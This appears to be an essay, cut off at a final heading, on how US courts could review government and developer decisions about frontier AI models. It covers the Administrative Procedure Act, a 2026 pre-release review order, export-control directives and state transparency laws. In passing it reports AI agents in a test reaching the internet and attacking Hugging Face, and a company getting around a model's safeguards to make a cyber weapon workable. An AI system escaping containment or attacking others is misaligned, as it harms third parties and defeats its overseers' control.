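# Procedural and Substantive Judicial Review of Frontier AI Safety Decisions

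## What a court examines when it reviews a safety decision

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. American courts have long reviewed the regulation of cars, nuclear power and tobacco in this way. The same process would apply to a government decision about a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Suppose a regulator refused to let a developer (a company that trains frontier models) release a new model, and the developer sued. The judge would ask whether the regulator had the power to refuse, took the steps the law requires and gave adequate reasons. The judge would not rerun the safety tests, because American judges mostly let the regulator decide whether a model is too dangerous.

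### Agencies and section 706

An administrative agency is a government body that carries out statutes on Congress's behalf. Agencies write rules that bind the public, decide who gets a licence or a benefit, and take action against people who break the law. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that an agency can act only where Congress has authorised it to, and that Congress lets people sue partly to hold agencies to that limit.

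The main statute for such suits is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), now the leading case on how judges read agencies' statutes, the Supreme Court repeated an older description of the Act as "a check upon administrators whose zeal might otherwise have carried them to excesses".

Section 706 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, contains the instructions to judges. They must "hold unlawful and set aside" an agency's action on any of six grounds. Three of these do most of the work in a dispute over safety:

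- the action is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law";
- it is "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations";
- the agency acted "without observance of procedure required by law".

Another ground covers violations of constitutional rights. The remaining two are narrower. One applies to findings "unsupported by substantial evidence" after a formal hearing, and the other applies in the unusual case where the court may try the facts afresh. If a regulator fails to act, a separate clause lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Judges must also take account of "prejudicial error", so they need not overturn a decision over a mistake that made no difference.

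### Four questions inside two words

Lawyers usually sort these grounds into two kinds. In procedural review, a court checks whether the decision-maker followed the steps the law requires, such as notice, a chance to respond and consultation. In substantive review, it checks whether the decision itself is lawful, supported by the evidence or correct. The term "substantive" is ambiguous because it covers both the reading of a statute, which judges now decide for themselves, and the merits of a safety judgement, which they mostly leave to the decision-maker. This section uses four questions to distinguish these issues.

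Congress might tell an agency to license a frontier model only if it poses no unreasonable risk, and the agency might refuse a licence because a model gave too much help with biological weapons in testing.

| Question | In the imagined case | Words of section 706 | Whose answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Does the statute cover this model and this kind of risk? | "in excess of statutory jurisdiction" | The court's |
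| Procedure | Did the developer get the notice and the hearing that the law requires? | "without observance of procedure" | The court's, though it may not invent extra steps |
| Reasons | Did the agency explain how the test results led it to refuse, and answer the developer's objections? | "arbitrary, capricious" | The agency's, if it reasoned adequately |
| Outcome | Is the model in fact too dangerous to release? | None directly | The agency's; the court normally declines to answer |

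The entries in the last column differ in deference, which is the weight a court gives to the decision-maker's own view of the law, the facts or the right policy.

Courts now defer very little to an agency on the extent of its legal authority. For forty years they accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable, a rule known as *Chevron* deference after the 1984 case that established it. *Loper Bright* ended that rule. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, and although they may find the agency's view persuasive, they don't have to follow it. Sometimes, however, the best reading is that Congress left a choice to the agency, for instance by using a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then sets the limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

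On procedure, the judge compares what the agency did with what the law required. The Supreme Court has repeatedly told lower courts not to add requirements of their own, most pointedly in 2015, when it threw out one that some of them had imposed on agencies changing their published interpretations of their own rules. A developer can therefore object that the agency skipped a comment period required by statute, but not that it should have held an optional one because doing so would have been wiser.

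Courts explicitly decline to judge whether an agency reached the right outcome. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a Supreme Court case about a railway, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a court reviewing an agency's discretion asks "not whether it agrees with the agency decision" but only whether the action was "reasonable and reasonably explained". However, a court will strike down a decision so implausible that no difference of expert opinion could account for it, which comes very close to calling the decision wrong.

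### Reasons, between procedure and substance

Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, courts set aside agency decisions that are not reasonable and reasonably explained. Open Casebook's *Review of Agency Determinations of Policy*, a teaching text, notes that Congress could have left agencies free to act within their authority, but chose to let courts strike down even an action "perfectly within statutory bounds". The modern version of the test comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car airbags. In its more demanding form, hard-look review, the court checks that the agency weighed the evidence, the alternatives and the objections.

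This kind of review resembles procedural review in that a court can fault the explanation without calling the decision wrong, and the agency may come back with better reasons for the same result. But a court can't test an explanation without looking at the evidence behind it, which brings the review closer to substance. Legal writers classify the test as both procedural and substantive. Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Agency Decisions (APA Section 706)* introduces it as a way to determine whether actions are "substantively unlawful". Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists the requirements appeals courts use to enforce it, which look procedural. The agency's proposal must foreshadow its final rule and disclose the data behind it, and the final rule must answer well-supported criticism.

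*Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) opens with a case that shows procedural and substantive review together. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to disclose more about buying back their own shares. It published 179 pages justifying its final rule and responding to comments. In 2023 a federal appeals court still held the rule arbitrary and capricious, because the commission had failed to respond to comments and had not done a proper cost-benefit analysis. Failing to respond to comments sounds like a procedural error, but the judges also faulted the commission for failing to show that improper buybacks were "a genuine problem", which is a complaint about whether the rule was worth having.

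Disputes often center on the arbitrary-and-capricious clause because it is what the Congressional Research Service calls a catch-all, covering the facts an agency finds in informal proceedings and most of its policy choices. A challenger who cannot show that the agency lacked authority or skipped a required step can usually find an objection that it answered thinly. Phillips and Moffa recount that opponents of new rules have learned to file long, detailed comments for this reason, and that agencies have responded with ever longer explanations. The extra length does not seem to help the agencies, since Moffa's earlier research found no significant link between the length of a rule's published explanation and its survival in court.

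Most challenged rules survive review, but regulators face a substantial risk of losing. Phillips and Moffa collect the main counts. Miles and Sunstein found that appeals court judges voted against the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board about 36% of the time when the agency was accused of acting arbitrarily, in decisions from 1996 to 2006. Czarnezki found that the environmental agency lost 31% of a sample of 93 appeals from 2003 to 2005. In Moffa's own set of challenged environmental rules from 1972 to 2022, the loss rate was about 45%. These figures come from pollution and labour law, so they apply only loosely to a future AI regulator.

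They also don't show that bad reasons cause most defeats. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll 2021) found that the first Trump administration won only 23% of challenges to its agencies' actions, against roughly 70% for earlier administrations. Poor analysis and skipped procedures contributed, but by far the largest group of losses involved agencies that had acted outside their statutory authority. Litigants probably argue more about an agency's reasons than about any other question, but lack of authority can still cause more losses, at least when an administration is pushing hard against the limits of its statutes.

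The duty to give reasons is also less secure than its age suggests, because judges created much of it. When Congress wrote "arbitrary" and "capricious" into the Act, the Supreme Court's most recent decision on the phrase, from 1935, had upheld an agency because its lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Pierce wants to keep the modern duty and even extend it to the President, but he concedes that justices who stick closely to statutory text could make a good case for cutting it back. The Court has not cut it back so far, and it applied the duty in a unanimous opinion in 2025.

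### When the label decides the case

Since *Loper Bright*, much depends on whether a judge sees a dispute as a question of law or as one of fact and discretion. In *Seven County*, the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry oil out of Utah after preparing an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the statement deficient because it did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. The statute required a "detailed" statement, and the justices treated the meaning of "detailed" as a question of law for judges, but the amount of detail this statement needed as a question of fact and discretion for the board.

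The *Harvard Law Review*'s unsigned comment on the ruling, also titled *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), objects that the Court could just as easily have set the required level of detail itself rather than leaving it to the agency, and that it spent only a few sentences on this choice. Under *Chevron* the choice mattered little, since agencies received some deference either way. The comment cites Miles and Sunstein's finding that courts upheld agencies at about the same rate, around 64%, whether the dispute was over arbitrariness or the meaning of a statute. Now courts decide what a statute means for themselves, but still defer substantially to agencies when the dispute is over arbitrariness.

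*Loper Bright* partly answers this by treating whether Congress delegated a choice as a question of law, which the court decides first and on its own. Bolinder (2026) urges courts to keep this step separate from their review of the agency's policy choice. Judges who review policy too severely substitute their own preferences for those of the agency's experts, and deferring too early returns to agencies the legal questions that *Loper Bright* assigned to courts. This advice is sound, but it does not help courts tell legal questions from policy ones. If a statute required "adequate" safety testing of frontier models, the developer and the regulator would dispute whether the court should define "adequate" or the regulator had discretion in applying it, and whoever won that dispute would be much more likely to win the case.

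### The record, the form of the decision and the court's order

The administrative record consists of the documents and evidence before the agency when it decided. Courts normally consider only that record, and the agency's lawyers cannot defend the decision with reasons the agency did not give at the time. Phillips and Moffa complain that judges in practice read little beyond the published explanation, and they want courts to accept memoranda and emails from the period as evidence of the agency's thinking.

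Agencies act mainly through rulemaking and adjudication. In rulemaking, an agency issues a statement of law or policy for the future, usually one that binds a whole class of people, such as a general testing standard for all developers. In adjudication, it decides a particular matter and issues an order, such as a refusal to license one model. The definitions in the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* classify licensing as adjudication.

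A court that finds a serious error can remand the decision, which sends it back for the agency to reconsider or explain better, or vacate it, which cancels it. In the railway case, the appeals court vacated the board's approval and part of the environmental statement, then remanded. Some courts remand without vacating, which leaves the decision in force while the agency does more work. Marotta suggests in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* that the Supreme Court's ruling may implicitly endorse this practice.

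### Which AI safety decisions could reach a court

Under the Act, courts can generally review only final agency action, meaning a decision that ends the agency's deliberation and has legal consequences. Several kinds of decision about frontier models could qualify, but one important kind could not.

- A licence granted or refused. The Act's definition of "license" takes in any permit, certificate, approval or "other form of permission", so a compulsory safety sign-off before release would count whatever its name. The decision might well turn on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular model is acceptably safe in a particular use. A developer would challenge a refusal. Someone whom the release would concretely injure might challenge a grant.
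- A restriction on release, such as an order to withhold a model, to offer it only to vetted customers or to add safeguards. The Act treats as a "sanction" any "limitation, or other condition affecting the freedom of a person", and a corporation is a person for this purpose.
- An exclusion from government supply, which stops a developer from selling to public bodies or their contractors. The litigation between the developer Anthropic and the US defence department concerns a decision of this kind.
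- A fine. Some of these would begin in a courtroom instead of arriving there on review, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that defendants are entitled to a jury when an agency seeks certain civil penalties.
- A regulator's failure to act. The Act counts this as agency action, and a court can order a step that the law requires. A bare decision not to enforce the law against a particular company is much harder to attack, since courts presume that they cannot review it.
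- A developer's own choice to release a model. A company is not an "authority of the Government of the United States", the Act's phrase for an agency, so section 706 does not apply to it. Anyone who wants a judge to examine the release has to find a duty somewhere else, perhaps in a contract, in the law of negligence or in a statute that holds developers to their safety frameworks, the rules they publish for testing models for severe risks and deciding when to hold them back.

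## Establishing that there is a government decision to review

Before a judge considers the agency's authority, procedure or reasons, the challenger must show that there is a decision a court can review. An agency must have made the decision, it must be final, the law must not leave it wholly to the agency's discretion, and the challenger must have suffered harm that a court order could remedy. A developer would pass these tests easily if a regulator had rejected its licence application, but the US government doesn't license frontier models. Since June 2026 it has examined some of them before release under an arrangement it calls voluntary, and a court might find very little in that arrangement to review.

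### The federal arrangement

President Trump created the arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three bodies lead the work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence for the military, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks. They had 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a framework for developers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

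Trump named no statute as authority for the order, citing only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America". Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". No federal statute creates such a licence either. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed compulsory testing among the options Congress might consider, and noted that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points out that a President can use an executive order to enforce powers Congress has already granted, but not to create a licensing regime.

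The agencies finished the framework by the start of August, and the White House kept it secret. An unnamed official conceded that it was unclassified but told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a group seeking the text, collects what journalists learned about it. By their account, it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private. The model stays in a high-security environment for the 30 days, with access logged and the company's own employees restricted from using it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

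Two events in June made developers doubt that they could decline. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably determine users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department acted under export-control law, outside the new framework. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

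On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light in July.

### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics on the left and the right describe the result as licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too, and it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to judicial review. The libertarian Cato Institute calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one, because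 a formal licensing agency would have to give public reasons and hear appeals, while an informal process is "essentially undisputable".

The administration's defence starts with the order, which presents the review as cooperation with industry and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also defended the June directive. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said a trusted company had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon workable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

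Sacks's account justifies the directive as a response to danger, but it also supports the critics because it describes a request, a refusal and then an order. One such sequence does not prove that every request is backed by a threat. Even if developers are right to feel threatened, a court may not be able to intervene, because the Administrative Procedure Act's tests depend mainly on legal effect.

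### Who decided, and with what legal effect

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Act. Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress because of how the census counted federal employees overseas. The Commerce Secretary's census report had no direct effect until the President sent the figures to Congress, and the Act did not cover the President's action. A developer therefore can't use the Act to challenge Order 14409 itself, though it can sue an agency over what the agency does to carry out the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that in limited situations courts will also hear a claim, outside the Act, that an official acted with no legal power at all.

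A Supreme Court ruling from August 2026 suggests how a direct challenge to Order 14409 might fail. The justices voted six to three to dismiss a challenge by several states to the President's directives on postal ballots. CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) quotes the reason, which was that the disputed provisions required and forbade nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch". Section 3 of Order 14409 similarly gives instructions to agencies but only invitations to developers.

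Under the two-part test for finality from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deliberating and its decision must have legal consequences. In *Bennett*, ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a wildlife agency's written opinion about water levels in two reservoirs. The opinion was formally advice to another agency, but the Court held it final because the agency receiving it could harm endangered fish without penalty if it followed the opinion's conditions, and risked penalties otherwise.

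An NSA finding that a model is "covered" would probably meet the first part of that test. The second part would be harder to meet, since the developer could still legally release the model the next day. That would change if the finding affected the developer's legal position. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Court allowed a company to challenge a finding that its land contained federally protected waters, partly because the opposite finding would have shielded it from government enforcement for five years. If Congress gave developers legal protection for releasing models that the NSA had found not to be covered, a developer whose model was found to be covered could make a similar argument.

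### Requests that a developer feels unable to refuse

The government request behind OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to challenge than a formal finding. The Act defines agency action as a rule, order, licence, sanction or grant of relief, or the equivalent or denial of one of these, and some courts have held that negotiating positions and press releases fall outside the definition. A request that a company may lawfully decline also has no legal consequences under *Bennett*. If the request came from the President or his personal staff, the government can also argue that no agency acted. If officials made it by telephone, a court may have no document to examine.

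The developer is the obvious plaintiff, but it has reason not to sue, since it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Customers and users could sue instead, but they would have to show that the government's pressure caused the delay, rather than the developer's own judgement. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing their posts. They lost for lack of standing, mainly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and the users could not trace particular removals to particular officials. An AI developer usually has its own safety reasons for a slow release, so its customers would face the same difficulty.

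A request would most clearly be reviewable if it came as a written decision that forbids release or penalizes it. Judges also disregard an agency's label for a document if the agency treats the document as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court reviewed "guidance" on pollution monitoring because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected officials and companies to follow it as if it were a rule. A developer could make the same argument if the secret framework contained fixed conditions that agencies enforced in practice, but it would have to be able to show the judge the text. An agency action can also be final even if it is announced informally. In the Anthropic litigation, a court found that an order posted on social media was final agency action.

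A threat can also support a constitutional claim. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending booksellers' suppliers "advice" about objectionable books, because the notices hinted at prosecution and police officers followed them up. A developer could rely on that case if officials used threats to suppress speech. It would need evidence of the threat, and it would have to persuade the court that releasing a model, or the text a model produces, counts as protected speech. If officials made a polite request two weeks after another company's models went offline, a judge would want evidence linking the two events, even if the request felt like a threat.

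De Mooy's proposals for the framework would remove much of this uncertainty. She wants every review to end in one of a fixed list of outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal, and the model to be cleared by default when time runs out. To hold a model back for longer, officials would have to name the legal power they were using. Her aim is to make the process fairer, but the proposals would also produce decisions that a court could recognise as final.

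### The export-control exemption

Unlike a request, the June directive was legally binding. It named one company and two models, and it made access by foreign nationals unlawful without a licence. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts functions exercised under the export-control statute from the Act's judicial review provisions, with two exceptions. A developer therefore probably could not challenge the directive as arbitrary and capricious, even though it was the federal government's most clearly binding decision about a frontier model in 2026.

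Courts read such exemptions narrowly when the challenger alleges a breach of the Constitution, and they may still hear the rare claim that an official acted wholly outside the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an "export", which affects whether the department has authority over it. But a plaintiff who makes that argument has to show that the department plainly lacked the power. Under the Act, the plaintiff could also have won by showing that the department explained its decision badly.

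### Choices that the law leaves to the agency

The Act also excludes decisions "committed to agency discretion by law", including those made under a statute so broad that a court has "no law to apply". In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that an agency's refusal to enforce is presumed unreviewable. Such a refusal involves weighing the agency's resources, priorities and chances of success, which the agency can do better than a judge. A challenger can overcome the presumption by pointing to a statute that tells the agency how to use its enforcement powers.

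The selection of trusted partners could fall within this exclusion. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published criteria for choosing them. A security company left off the list would need a legal standard against which a judge could assess that decision, and there may not be one. The lack of a statute helps a developer that resists a binding order, because the agency would lack authority to issue it, but it hurts a company that objects to how officials choose partners, because no statute governs that choice. Published criteria that bound the agencies would give the excluded company a standard to rely on.

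### Who can sue

A plaintiff must also have standing, which requires a concrete and particular injury that the defendant's action caused and a favourable ruling would probably remedy. A developer forbidden to sell its model obviously has such an injury. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models and sued over the June directive, probably had one too. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company's development team included Canadians working from Canada, so the order affected it directly. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

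Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. If the case had continued, the government could have argued that it was moot, meaning nothing remained for a court to decide. A defendant can't normally end a case just by stopping the challenged conduct, but some appeals courts are more willing to trust the government not to resume it. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. A court can still hear a type of dispute that always ends too soon for a ruling, but the plaintiff must show a reasonable prospect of suffering the same thing again.

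Rivals can often sue too. In *Association of Data Processing v. Camp* (1970), the Supreme Court let data-processing companies challenge a ruling that allowed banks into their market. A developer still waiting for clearance might say that an agency had unlawfully cleared a competitor first, and a security company left off the trusted-partner list might say that rivals on the list could sell a better product. Each would also have to show that its interest is arguably among those the relevant statute protects. Judges apply that requirement generously, but they can apply it only where there is a relevant statute.

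Public-interest groups have the most trouble establishing standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion challenged FDA decisions that had made an abortion drug easier to obtain. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing because they neither used nor prescribed the drug, and that an organisation can't create an injury by spending money to oppose a policy. An AI safety group objecting to the release of a dangerous model would also lack standing unless the release threatened one of its members in particular.

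Increased risk can count as an injury. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, after expert evidence suggested that two to four of its nearly half a million members would get skin cancer because of the rule. Nobody can yet produce an estimate like that for a frontier model. Courts also look for an injury that sets the plaintiff apart from the general public, so a small chance of a catastrophe that would affect everyone is a weak basis for standing, even though it may be a strong reason to regulate.

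### The lawsuit over the secret framework

If a federal agency refuses a request for records, the requester can sue for them under the Freedom of Information Act without showing any other harm. On 1 September 2026, the non-profit group Protect Democracy brought such a suit against the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Complaint* (2026) connects secrecy with the lack of judicial review: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which AI companies help to find and repair software flaws.

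The two sides agreed in September on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government offered as the record of its legal authority;
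- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June and September, which identified trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government relied on exemptions for national security, confidential business information, privileged advice and material protected by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. It claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so the government will have to reconcile its claim with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. No court had ruled on the refusal by 6 November.

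In such cases the judge decides independently whether an exemption applies, and the agency has to justify withholding the documents. In principle this is much stricter than arbitrary-and-capricious review, although judges give considerable weight to officials' statements about national security. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would only get documents, and someone with standing would still have to sue separately over whether the arrangement is lawful. The 28 messages might matter more than the framework in that second case, because a message that clears named partners for access to a particular model looks more like a decision than a general description of a voluntary process does.

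### When the government does nothing

A group worried about dangerous models may instead complain that no regulator is acting. The Supreme Court limited judges' power to make agencies act in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management had let off-road vehicles damage land that a statute required it to keep fit for preservation as wilderness. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because a judge can order only a discrete action that the law requires, and the bureau could choose how to meet its general duty. Otherwise, judges would be supervising the daily management of whole programmes.

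Under a future AI statute, a court's power to make the regulator act would depend largely on how Congress worded the duty. If the regulator had to test each frontier model within 60 days of receiving it, a court could order an overdue test but could not dictate the result. A duty to "protect the public from catastrophic risk" would be too general for a court to order anything specific. Order 14409 contains deadlines and discrete tasks, but Trump included a clause saying that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a group could not use the order to make the NSA test a particular model.

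A group can also petition an agency to make a rule and challenge a refusal. In 1999 several organisations asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and it refused in 2003. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that courts can review such a refusal, though very deferentially. It distinguished *Chaney* because agencies refuse petitions less often than they decline to enforce, these refusals more often involve legal questions, and the agency has to explain them publicly. Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were already taking its coastal land, and the Court applied the standing requirements more leniently because it was a state.

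For frontier models, this route will mostly be unavailable until a statute gives an agency power to make rules about them. The Commerce Department has wide power over exports, but the exemption that shields its export decisions from judicial review also removes the public's right under the Act to petition for export rules. If Congress created an AI regulator with rulemaking powers, the Court's treatment of the EPA's reasons would matter. The EPA had argued, among other things, that voluntary government programmes were already dealing with climate change. The Court held that this was no reason to avoid deciding whether the gases endangered the public, which was the statutory question. If Congress told the AI regulator to judge whether frontier models are dangerous, it could not refuse merely because developers already took part in a voluntary review.

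## Holding a developer to its own safety framework

A frontier model's developer usually decides whether to release it, so the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply. The developer also doesn't get the deference that courts give agencies. Judges defer to agencies on policy because Congress gave agencies the power to make those choices and can take it back. Nobody delegated such power to OpenAI or Anthropic, which may release a model because no law forbids it.

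The most likely grounds for a challenge are the new state transparency statutes, company law and negligence. All three lead to ordinary civil litigation, which has no administrative record. Each side can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and call experts, and the developer can defend a release with reasons that nobody wrote down at the time. The plaintiff usually has to prove a breach, whereas someone challenging an agency can win by showing that it reasoned badly.

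### The California and New York statutes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made safety frameworks legally binding from 1 January 2026. The Act (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control.

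The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

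New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Attorney General brings those cases, and the bill expressly creates no private right to sue.

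As the law firm Davis Polk explains, New York also lets its Department of Financial Services make rules after notice and comment. Those rules might eventually specify in more detail what a framework must contain, and a developer could then challenge them as state agency action. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department before operating in New York, but the statement covers ownership and contact details and isn't a safety approval.

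Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. KPMG notes that it adds annual compliance audits by independent third parties, which would give a state evidence of a breach that it might otherwise struggle to obtain.

### Enforcement and federal opposition

SB 53 appears to have led to no penalty or court ruling in its first eleven months. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for a mandatory incident report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the Act's reporting categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the caption of its complaint cited the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

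The federal government opposes laws of this kind. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can't cancel a state statute by itself. Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law through an act of Congress or a valid rule made under one. SB 53 was still in effect in November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues published *Trust but Verify* (2026), which gives advice on implementing it.

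A developer might also argue that compulsory publication violates its freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X when it made that argument against a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. California would have a better argument defending SB 53, which requires descriptions of risk management rather than opinions on contested speech. If a challenge to the publication duty succeeded, though, the state could have little left to enforce, because the duty to comply with a framework depends on having one.

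### Following a framework and having an adequate one

Under SB 53, a judge would mostly compare the developer's conduct with the developer's own rules. A company breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but the Act does not require the framework to keep risk below a given level. The framework must cover how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", and a company could satisfy that by accurately describing a weak review. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while letting government verify their claims.

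Following a framework doesn't show that a model is safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a safety case must also justify the framework, for instance by explaining why models below its danger thresholds are safe enough to release. SB 53 doesn't require that explanation, so a court hearing a penalty case would probably refuse to rule on whether the thresholds were too high.

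The company's own wording can still bring the adequacy of safeguards into the case. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that a model with "high" capability in a dangerous area would have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A judge might read this as a promise about the result and hear experts on whether the safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI also assigned an internal safety group to review safeguards and advise the company's leaders, so it could say it had promised only that those people would judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. On that reading, the court would check that they had done so. The second reading is easier for a judge to apply, but it would leave "sufficiently" with almost no legal force.

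A dispute over the same document arose in February 2026, after OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required against a model going rogue. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, and it had set out that reading of the framework in the model's safety report.

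A court would have to decide what the framework meant. No established doctrine requires judges to accept a company's reading of its own safety rules, and in contract disputes they often read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. Judges are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking a rule too vague to give fair warning. That argument seems weaker when the company wrote the rule itself, but a judge might accept it if safety staff had consistently followed a plausible interpretation before the dispute began.

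The ban on misleading statements could take a court further into substantive review. If a developer announces that a model poses no catastrophic risk, a judge can't decide whether the statement is false without considering how dangerous the model is. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances", so the developer could be wrong and still win. The court would ask whether the available evidence supported the developer's conclusion, which resembles arbitrary-and-capricious review of an agency's reasons. The Act has no matching defence for a developer that breaches its framework in good faith.

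### Weakening the framework first

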